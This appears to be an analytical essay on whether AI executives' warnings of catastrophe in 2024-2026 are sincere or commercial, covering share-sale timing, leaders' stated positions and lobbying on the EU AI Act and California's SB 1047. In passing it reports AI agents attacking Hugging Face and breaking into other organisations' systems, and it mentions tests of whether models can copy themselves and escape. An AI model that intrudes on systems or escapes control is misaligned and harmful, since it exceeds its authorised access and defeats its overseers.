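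Within hours, Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, so the heads of three leading AI companies were publicly asking for one (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman wrote that pacing the frontier had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). He also promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) notes that these three words committed Musk to nothing, and that neither he nor Altman had spoken up for the idea again by 17 September, although President Trump had called it a "sick conspiracy" on the 14th. Musk's reply is very weak evidence that he was sincere. Altman's promise is better evidence, because outsiders could later check whether he had kept it.

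On 18 September, Reuters cited three sources who said Anthropic was thinking of "rolling out" a new model before its share sale to counter OpenAI's momentum (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026, *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*). The story has often been used as proof of hypocrisy, but Reuters did not report that Anthropic was bringing a release forward, and one source said that safety tests were part of the discussion. Amodei had also written that pacing did not mean an end to training or technical progress. Still, Anthropic was considering a launch in response to a competitor's success just after asking everyone to slow down.

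Astra took about 13% of the business spending on AI that the expenses firm Ramp tracks, against 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, and some investors were asking whether Anthropic would keep its lead. This makes the essay's timing hard to interpret, because a critic could have found a motive whether Anthropic was ahead or slipping. A slowdown would have either preserved its lead or held back the rival that was overtaking it.

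One passage in the essay is some evidence against a purely commercial motive. Amodei warned readers against treating the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, and said that similar though less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic. If he had wanted to take customers from OpenAI that month, he could easily have blamed it instead. Spreading the blame does help the case for industry-wide rules, so the passage is weaker evidence against the claim that he was seeking regulation than against the claim that he was seeking sales.

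Ahead of its share sale, Anthropic had announced its confidential draft prospectus in a brief notice that cited the securities rule on such announcements. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) also dates the draft to June. Anthropic (2026) made its filing public on 26 October. The filing, written for investors, was milder in tone than the essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger "quite a lot". Trading began on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

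Part 2 of the essay followed eleven days later, on 30 November, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on what AI's builders do, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

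Part 2 coincides with the share sale if the window includes the days afterwards, but it can't have persuaded anyone to buy shares because the sale was already over. It was better timed to influence legislators, coming after the midterm elections and shortly before a new Congress. American securities law may also explain part of the gap, because it restricts how a company may promote itself while it is preparing to sell shares. This gives a chief executive with something dramatic to say a reason to wait, whether or not the warning is sincere.

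Amodei also revealed in Part 2 that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he says the company had "recently decided" on this. The company may not have decided by 19 November, but if it had, it told the public about the delay only after investors had paid. A leader who was exaggerating the danger and thought caution would impress investors would have announced the delay before the sale. He would have kept quiet until afterwards if he thought it would frighten them, but so would a sincere leader whose lawyers told him to.

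### Should Amodei have delayed the share sale?

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but five days after the September essay he argued that Amodei's worry did not outweigh his commercial ambition. "He is not worried enough to delay going public", Karpf wrote, noting that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Altman had just put off OpenAI's sale and given safety as the reason, and the contrast makes Karpf's objection look stronger.

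Wang and colleagues reported that Anthropic had already pushed the sale back from earlier plans and might wait until after the November elections. But they did not give safety as a reason, so the delay does little to answer Karpf. Altman's delay is also a poor standard, because there were market reasons for it.

Amodei could reply that selling shares is different from speeding up AI, and that Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. But by the same reading, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, and its operations were bringing in cash. Anthropic could probably have waited a few months to sell shares without falling behind.

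Going public also makes it harder for a company to slow down, because shareholders regularly ask about growth. Karpf's article only touches on this. Altman made the same argument about OpenAI, telling Fortune that it needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Someone who expected to need the freedom to stop within 6 to 12 months would have had good reason to keep that freedom. Anthropic's founders did keep most of the voting power, which gives them some protection from this pressure.

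Karpf's objection is sound but limited. Amodei made some commitments that autumn but did not stop the share sale. That is close to what we would expect from convenient belief, where someone makes real sacrifices but none that affect the main business. It is much weaker evidence of deliberate exaggeration, because a frightened person who believed that Anthropic's success made the world safer would also have sold the shares.

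### New models as a common cause

Even if warnings coincided with fundraising more often than chance would explain, one might not have caused the other. A new model can both impress investors and frighten the people who built it, leading to investment and warnings at about the same time.

Altman spoke of "lights out" in January 2023, 11 days before Microsoft announced its investment in OpenAI, and published his essay on existential risk in February. At the time, the public knew only ChatGPT, but Altman and Microsoft had already seen GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training it the previous August, and Microsoft was building its new search engine on it. GPT-4 may therefore explain both the January warning and the investment, a possibility that a critic looking only at the dates could easily miss.

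The same thing could have happened in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April because of what it could do, and raised money in May. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $65 billion by the end of July. Growth like that makes a company ready for the stock market. If it came from rapidly improving models, those models would also give an already worried chief executive more cause for concern. Amodei's first reason for the September essay was that progress had sped up.

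To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which a model improved sharply while its maker had no need of money, or in which a company raised money without much of an advance in its models. Warnings that coincided with model improvements would favour sincerity, while warnings that coincided with fundraising would favour hype. OpenAI in September 2026 is close to the first kind of case. After years of sounding calm, Altman became more alarmed while putting off the sale that alarm was supposed to help. But his own company's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, which made reassurance less believable and gave him a reason to describe the danger as the whole industry's problem, since that was the least embarrassing explanation for him.

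## Which companies' leaders warn and which do not

Defenders of the labs often argue that if warnings of catastrophe helped sell AI, every company that sells AI should be issuing them. Comparing companies avoids one weakness of the evidence on timing, because all the companies face the same news in any given month. But it is hard to decide which companies to compare and what counts as a warning.

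### Lovely's survey of 2024

In December 2024 Garrison Lovely reviewed technology executives' public statements for an article in Obsolete. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already said a lot about extinction, so he concentrated on the rest of the industry. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms worth over $1 trillion each, and all nine had beaten the American stock market since ChatGPT came out. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large models, had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in market value. Lovely reasoned that if fear of AI was good for business, these companies' leaders should have been spreading it.

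He found that only Musk had said explicitly that AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". When Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". By 2024 he said only that nothing his field was likely to build in the next year came close to posing that kind of risk. Amazon's chairman, Jeff Bezos, thought the idea of a murderous AI overlord was overhyped, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, didn't mention extinction in a glowing letter to shareholders. Tim Cook of Apple was asked about it on breakfast television and called for regulation without answering the question. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven, although he also said that no AI should be able to learn without a person involved.

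Google was harder to classify. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told *60 Minutes* in 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might someday lose control of it. The interviewer then recast this in a voice-over as a remark about disinformation and fake images. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, spoke of "existential risk" but mainly meant people using AI to hurt other people, and he wanted the United States to race China to AGI.

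Lovely concluded that leaders of the biggest companies play down the danger, as one would expect of corporate executives, and that most of the industry would rather avoid regulation than attract attention.

Microsoft and Amazon are the most informative companies in his survey, because each had invested billions in a lab whose leader was giving warnings. Five months after Microsoft announced its large investment in OpenAI, whose models it was building into its own products, Nadella said he was not worried. Three months after Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion, Bezos said AI was more likely to save people than destroy them. If fear helped to sell these labs' models, Microsoft and Amazon stood to share in the profits, yet their leaders did not repeat the warnings. They may have thought the warnings worked better coming from the labs, but it seems more likely that they didn't expect them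 to appeal to customers.

### Positions in 2026

The leaders divided more openly after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay that evening. With his endorsement, the leaders of the four biggest labs had all backed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Microsoft's position had changed a lot since 2023. Nadella now welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of outside evaluators working inside the labs, though he objected to a handful of companies running the effort. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity would be an immense challenge. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports these remarks alongside those of the executives who disagreed.

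Zuckerberg said AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that labs already have a reason to make their models behave, because people won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety concerns without first asking everyone else to do the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that Huang argued something similar at a conference the same day, saying companies should pause if a product was unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has no plans to slow down either, according to Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*.

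Chinese company leaders have mostly stayed out of the argument. Parekh tabulated the views of fourteen prominent people and institutions and found that nobody in China was writing essays like Amodei's. We can infer little from this about what Chinese executives believe, because any who agreed with Amodei had a good reason to keep quiet. Two days after his September essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked about it, criticised "fear-mongering".

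Government advisers have said more. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But Gao also wanted restrictions on systems that might rewrite their own goals. He evidently takes loss of control seriously and still opposes a general slowdown, so it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who opposes a slowdown sees no danger.

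| Company | AI business | Leaders on catastrophe | On a slowdown, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Young; sells access to closed models | Amodei warns | Proposed it |
| OpenAI | Young; sells access to mostly closed models | Altman warned, grew calmer, then warned again | For |
| xAI | Young, now part of SpaceX; mostly closed models | Musk warns | For |
| Google | Large existing business; mostly closed models | Hassabis warns; Pichai has mentioned loss of control | Hassabis for |
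| Microsoft | Large existing business; sells its own and others' models | Nadella unworried in 2023, more cautious now | Welcomes pacing, with conditions |
| Meta | Large existing business; known for open models | Zuckerberg plays it down | Against |
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Huang calls it "complete nonsense" | Against |
| Mistral | Young; open models and custom tools for companies | Mensch talks about unruly agents, not extinction | Has no plans to slow |

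### How the count depends on the counter

Lovely found one leader who warned, and less than two years later Berkowitz found that all the biggest labs wanted to slow down. Some people changed their minds in between, but much of the difference comes from which companies each considered. Lovely excluded the labs that were already famous for warning, while Berkowitz looked only at labs and did not rank Meta among the top four. Lovely's method might give a different answer today, because SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic could now join a list of the most valuable companies. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion in September.

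The definition of a warning matters as much. Of the eight companies in the table plus Amazon and Apple, three (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) have a chief executive who has explicitly said that AI could kill everyone. If another senior executive's signature on the 2023 extinction statement also counts, Google and Microsoft bring the total to five of ten, because Hassabis and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, both signed it. By that broader definition, four of the five companies known for training the most capable models warn: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do, and Meta does not. The argument that warnings can't be good for sales because hardly any companies give them is fairly persuasive if three in ten warn, but not at all persuasive if four in five do.

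xAI shows another difficulty. Some defenders of the labs list it with Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a company that doesn't talk about doom, while Lovely describes its owner as having warned loudly for more than a decade. Both could be right if the company itself says little and Musk says a great deal. For the hype explanation, which is about leaders' motives, Musk's own words matter more. But someone testing whether fear sells chatbots would also want to know whether xAI puts it in the advertisements. Even Musk's personal record causes confusion. Berkowitz writes that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but he had joined the call for a moratorium in the spring of 2023.

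### What each business stands to gain

The argument also assumes that whatever sells one company's AI would sell another's. Critics disputed this early on. The day after the extinction statement came out, a researcher pointed out in The Conversation that almost everything needed to build something like ChatGPT was in published research, so there would soon be many free alternatives. An apparently leaked Google memo had likewise said that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a way to keep competitors out. Altman had suggested that the government license trustworthy developers, and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, said licences "are a kinda moat". On this view, fear helps companies with closed models and hurts those, like Meta, that release open ones.

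One of Lovely's readers raised the same objection, citing Microsoft as a company that could profit from both messages. Its subsidiary GitHub, where programmers share code, depends on open development, and its partner OpenAI benefits if people think powerful models are too dangerous to share.

The objection also applies to the other companies. Nvidia sells more chips when companies train more models, so a slowdown would reduce its orders. Meta would find it hard to warn that AI might kill everyone while publishing models online that it can't recall once thousands of people have copied them. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were rich before ChatGPT and have little need to seem more powerful, but they could lose a lot if frightened legislators regulate AI. A young lab with closed models, by contrast, has to persuade investors that its product will change the world, and if the product is also dangerous,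 customers have a reason to buy it from a careful company.

A narrower version of the sales explanation is that warnings help young companies that sell access to closed models and hurt most others. This fits the table much better than the broad version. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI warn, while Meta, Nvidia and Mistral do not. Google is the main exception, with an enormous existing business and a laboratory head who has worried about AI for many years.

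A good fit is weaker evidence, though, when critics choose the theory after seeing the facts. Sincere fear could also explain the link between closed models and warnings. People who fear AI have a reason to keep their models closed, as Sutskever argued in his 2016 email, and people who don't fear it have less reason to, so the same table would result if every leader in it were sincere.

The narrower version would be more credible if it correctly predicted how leaders' warnings change when their company's business changes. Leaders should sound less worried after their lab starts giving its models away, and more worried after it stops. Meta is a possible test case, because Parekh describes its open models as "resumed", which implies that it had stopped releasing them. If so, Zuckerberg should have sounded more worried during the gap, and someone could check this by reading everything he said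 in those months.

If the narrower version is right, a young lab's leaders should also warn less once the lab has a large, established business to protect. Altman did so for almost three years, but he resumed his warnings in September 2026, when OpenAI was bigger than ever. Musk kept warning after he merged xAI into SpaceX. These cases count against the narrower version, unless critics add that the warnings of 2026 served some other purpose, such as winning favourable rules.

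### Similar companies with different messages

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most similar of the labs. Both are young, sell access to closed models to many of the same customers, and have needed vast sums from investors. Yet in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Amodei was writing about catastrophe while OpenAI's Altman was mostly reassuring people. If the business model determined what leaders say about risk, the two should have sounded alike.

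A critic can reply that competitors often try to look different from each other. Volvo built its reputation on safety, and most other carmakers did not follow, although safety sells cars. Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible lab, as Huamani notes, so Altman may have had more to gain by offering customers something else. This reply is reasonable and considerably weakens the defenders' original argument, because if one company is already known for frightening warnings, its rivals may avoid them even if such warnings attract customers.

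Google and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising and can afford to train very large models, but Hassabis endorsed the slowdown and Zuckerberg rejected it. The two men disagreed before their companies had their current products. Hassabis was planning for the danger in DeepMind's early days, and Zuckerberg called the fear hysterical years before Meta released its first open large language model. Zuckerberg already had a big company to protect in 2016, so his view may have been convenient even then, but he didn't adopt it to defend open models.

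People inside a single company have disagreed too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) retells a New Yorker story about OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei worked there and hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how it could raise more money. If Hedley's memory is accurate, Brockman wanted to raise money and did not see safety as a way to do it. This is only indirect evidence about warnings, because the proposal concerned cooperation rather than publicity.

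Alexander also reproduces part of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei, who was not working in the technology industry at the time, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei's record of concern is therefore stronger than his cautious 2016 paper alone would suggest, and he, like Musk, was worried before he had a lab to promote.

Yann LeCun is a useful comparison because he changed employers without changing his opinion. He shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and then became the best-known sceptic of the three. He already worked at Facebook in 2014, when Zuckerberg brought him to the meeting meant to quieten Musk. He now runs a start-up, AMI Labs, and says he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. His case suggests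 that a start-up's need for investors is not enough to make its founder warn of catastrophe.

These cases support the idea that leaders held their views before they took their jobs. They are weaker evidence against the idea that leaders believe what is convenient, because people also choose employers who suit their opinions, and most of these leaders now hold jobs where their views are good for business.

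### Accusations from rivals

Many of the people who accuse the labs of selling fear compete with them or would lose money if the fear spread. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has been the most persistent. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's Dario Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). By August Amodei was calling Huang's account of his motives an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Asked in March 2026 about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Huang said that "warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*).

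Huang has given several explanations for why people make these warnings. In May 2026 he thought they were trying to be helpful, but that some chief executives acquire a "God complex" and imagine they know everything (Ma (2026), *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). In July he suggested that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026)). In September he said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" He rarely names anyone, so he may have had different people in mind each time. Still, conceit, lobbying and salesmanship are quite different motives, and Huang seems surer that the warnings are bad than of why people make them.

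Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that the more AI grows, and the fewer restrictions it faces, the more chips he can sell. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told the outlet that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. Karpf says much the same about Amodei, who is on the other side of the debate. Nvidia also supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if frightening people brought those labs more money, they would spend a lot of it on Huang's chips. He apparently expects to lose more from frightened customers and new laws than he would gain. Since he is well placed to judge, this is mild evidence against the sales version of the hype claim.

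Huang's opinion is unusual among people who study AI, though his interest does not make him wrong. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. An executive who calls the danger nonsense disagrees with that majority and profits from doing so, so Huang's motives deserve examination if Amodei's do.

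LeCun's criticism does not fit easily with the charge of hype. In 2024, Lovely described him as one of the loudest promoters of the idea that AI companies were stirring up fear to capture regulators. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If LeCun is right that Amodei is deluded, then Amodei believes his own warnings and isn't exaggerating on purpose. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the dispute. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, notes that his company, AMI Labs, builds world models, which are AI systems that learn how an environment behaves, for use in industry. Alexander puts the company's value at $3 billion. Its investors are betting on an alternative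 to the models that Amodei sells, so they would not welcome the claim that his models are about to become superintelligent.

Mensch made a version of the distraction charge when he called the American debate about safety a "cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", meaning labs whose agents had got loose. At the time, he was raising money for bigger models and promising to catch up with those competitors. He also said that agents with many tools can do unexpected things, and that Mistral gives its customers systems to monitor them. So Mensch mentions danger when he sells AI too, but it is a modest one that his company can help with, and business customers are probably more comfortable hearing about that than about extinction.

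In *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a Beijing analyst suggested that a slowdown would let Anthropic present weaker revenue growth as "responsible leadership" just before its share sale. This motive is more specific than those most critics offer, and investors could check it against the company's later results. The article also celebrates the popularity of Chinese open models, which it says account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. Those models would be harmed most if governments decided that open release was unsafe.

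When Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million. He added that OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, would lean towards broader releases, so his criticism was also a sales pitch. His opinion is worth something, because he knows how AI companies attract customers and had given plenty of warnings himself, but he had a reason to say this about Anthropic whether or not it was true. In September he agreed with Amodei that the labs needed to slow down, and he did not suggest that Amodei was marketing anything. The two positions are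 compatible, since his earlier objection was to the way Anthropic handled one model.

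## What the companies lobbied for and against

Jensen Huang's suspicion that some companies want "regulations to their advantage" is easier to check than most claims about motive, because companies usually put their requests to lawmakers in writing. If he is right, labs will ask for rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves, or will try to delay rules on what they already sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned of catastrophe, but since 2024 they have asked for increasingly different laws.

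### How a rule can help the companies it binds

Obeying a law often costs a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, hire an auditor and employ a few lawyers, at a total cost of $5 million a year. Before that cost, a large firm with $10 billion in annual revenue and a 20% profit margin makes $2 billion a year, while a small firm with $20 million in revenue and the same margin makes $4 million.

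| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10,000 million | $20 million |
| Profit before the law | $2,000 million | $4 million |
| Profit if the law covers everyone | $1,995 million | Loss of $1 million |
| Profit if the law exempts firms with revenue under $500 million | $1,995 million | $4 million |

Without an exemption, complying with the law costs the large firm 0.05% of its revenue and the small firm 25%, so the small firm will probably close. If two such firms close and the large firm wins all their customers, it gains $40 million in revenue and $8 million in profit, which leaves it $3 million better off after compliance costs. With the exemption, the small firms survive and the large firm is $5 million worse off. A large company that wanted a law in order to get rid of small competitors should therefore oppose size thresholds, or ask for very low ones.

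Thresholds don't protect every challenger, because a firm just above one pays the full amount and a firm just below will have to pay once it crosses.

Licensing can be harder on newcomers than the cost of compliance, because an agency can take years over an application or refuse it. Stigler's airline board is the standard example. Rules can also exclude companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anybody run it. Companies that keep their models on their own computers could comply with a law requiring them to be able to switch the models off or guard them from theft. But such a law would in effect ban publishing weights, because a company can't do either for copies on other people's computers, however much it spends.

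Established companies may also help to write the rules. If the law then requires what they already do, they can comply at little cost, while other companies have to change their practices.

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in American AI policy. They asked what captured policy would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 influence over academics. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The study records a small group's opinions from before most of the laws discussed below existed, and the experts could not know executives' motives. It is still a useful reminder that an industry can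 capture policy by weakening or preventing laws as well as by demanding strict ones.

### Altman asks for a licence

Altman made his best-known request to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, and Altman gave three. He wanted an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, including tests of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that the agency should be able to put a company out of business, Altman agreed.

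Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, testified that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies rather than create a new one. Graham was astonished that anyone could think such a transformative technology didn't need its own agency. IBM wanted much lighter rules than OpenAI did, and it argued for them in the ordinary way, by telling senators that AI was a tool already within people's control.

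Altman's written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was more guarded. Altman proposed that the government "consider" a combination of licensing or registration requirements, with incentives for full compliance. Registration could mean little more than filling in a form. He also suggested that a range of experts and organisations should develop and update the safety standards, and these would presumably have included AI companies. At the hearing, Senator Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job, but offered to send recommendations. The exchange was light-hearted, but it fits critics' concern that AI companies could capture their regulator.

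When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, Altman said he wanted it for the approach to AGI, which might take a long while, and not for what models could do at the time. Such a scheme would have exempted start-ups, which makes it a poor way of shutting them out, but it would also have exempted everything OpenAI was then selling. Bristow and colleagues had this kind of exemption in mind when they described firms that appear to ask for regulation while steering it away from their products.

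A sincere person who feared future AI rather than ChatGPT would also draw the line there. Altman had asked governments for something similar in early 2015, when he had no AI company, so his 2023 request looks like an old opinion that had become convenient. The request also carried little risk for him, since Congress had no licensing bill close to passing.

### OpenAI in Brussels

The European Union was much closer to passing a law. Its AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the "high-risk" category carries strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had spent part of the previous year trying to keep its models out of that category. The report drew on documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission.

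Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. An official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that the employees feared overregulation but did not explain what good regulation would be. That September, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company objected to an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people might mistake for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

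OpenAI got most of this. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave developers of powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained the models on copyrighted material. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, arguing that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that use AI in risky ways, not on those that build general-purpose models. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summarised OpenAI's paper as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's aims.

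Perrigo fairly contrasts this lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation, but the two don't quite contradict each other. OpenAI wrote its paper before it released ChatGPT, about models that nobody expected to cause human extinction, and a person can fear superintelligence and still think that an exam question written by GPT-3 is harmless. The documents show that OpenAI was good at resisting binding rules on its existing products.

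In the documents that Perrigo describes, OpenAI reassured officials that its products were safe and its precautions industry-leading, as a tobacco company would have done. This fits poorly with the hype explanation. If OpenAI had been using warnings of catastrophe to put off rules, one would expect it to have told the Commission to worry about extinction instead of exam questions.

### SB 1047

In 2024 California considered Senate Bill 1047, a bill about AI catastrophes introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to write and publish a safety plan, submit to audits, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* lists further duties. Developers would have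 had to be able to shut their systems down, send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, and take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Those that failed to comply could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties.

Most of the industry fought the bill. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and that Meta thought the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Neither Zuckerberg nor Andreessen had been warning about extinction, so their opposition was consistent with their public statements.

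OpenAI's opposition was harder to explain. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter marked "OPPOSE", signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon mainly argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle and states do not. He added that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, drive engineers out of California and weaken America's lead over China. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board. He did not say that any of the duties on developers was mistaken.

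The three federal bills Kwon endorsed, as he described them, lacked the comparable duties one would expect if he simply preferred federal rules. One gave the government's new AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, one widened access to research computing, and one funded AI education. None, by his description, would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model or made it write a safety plan. He also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which did require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but a president can cancel such an order, and Biden's successor soon did.

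Kwon's letter also doesn't fit the distraction version well. He told California that states could usefully legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring, while leaving catastrophic risk to the federal government. If he had been using warnings of extinction to distract lawmakers from present harms, he would have given the opposite advice.

### Did Anthropic oppose the bill?

Accounts of Anthropic's position on SB 1047 conflict. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that the company "publicly opposed" the bill. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes the company as supporting the amended bill with some reservations. Each account roughly matches one of two letters that Anthropic sent about a month apart, but slightly overstates the position in that letter.

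Anthropic (2024) sent the first letter, headed "Support if Amended", to the chair of an Assembly committee on 23 July. The company said that it did not support the bill in its current form, would support it if legislators made all of its changes, and "may or may not" support it if they made only some. Anthropic wanted to abolish a proposed state agency for frontier models. It wanted each company to decide what went into its own safety plan, and the state to penalise only companies that failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the developer was liable. Anthropic called this deterrence, as opposed to enforcement before any harm. It also asked for 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours.

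Legislators accepted many of these amendments and rejected many others. On 21 August, the same day that OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Amodei wrote that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He still disliked letting the attorney general seek a court order before any harm had occurred, and thought the audit rules were ambiguous. Anthropic, which had declined to support SB 1047 in July, now leaned towards it but neither formally endorsed nor opposed it, and Amodei never asked Newsom to sign it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

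Critics have reason to be unimpressed by the July letter. Anthropic asked California to remove much of the state's power to act before a disaster, which is the power someone who feared catastrophe would most want it to have. Liability after the fact is an odd remedy for the danger that worries Amodei most, because no one could sue if an AI killed everyone. Anthropic said that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and had found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product.

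But the letter is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to burden small competitors. Anthropic proposed letting the state raise the bill's size threshold over time, which would have exempted more companies. It also suggested that anyone modifying an existing large model be covered only after spending $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater, so that the duties would reach only large, well-resourced companies. Amodei told Newsom that the bill would affect companies like his own while "largely exempting smaller players". A company that hoped to profit from the closure of small rivals, as in the worked example above, would have asked for the law to cover those rivals.

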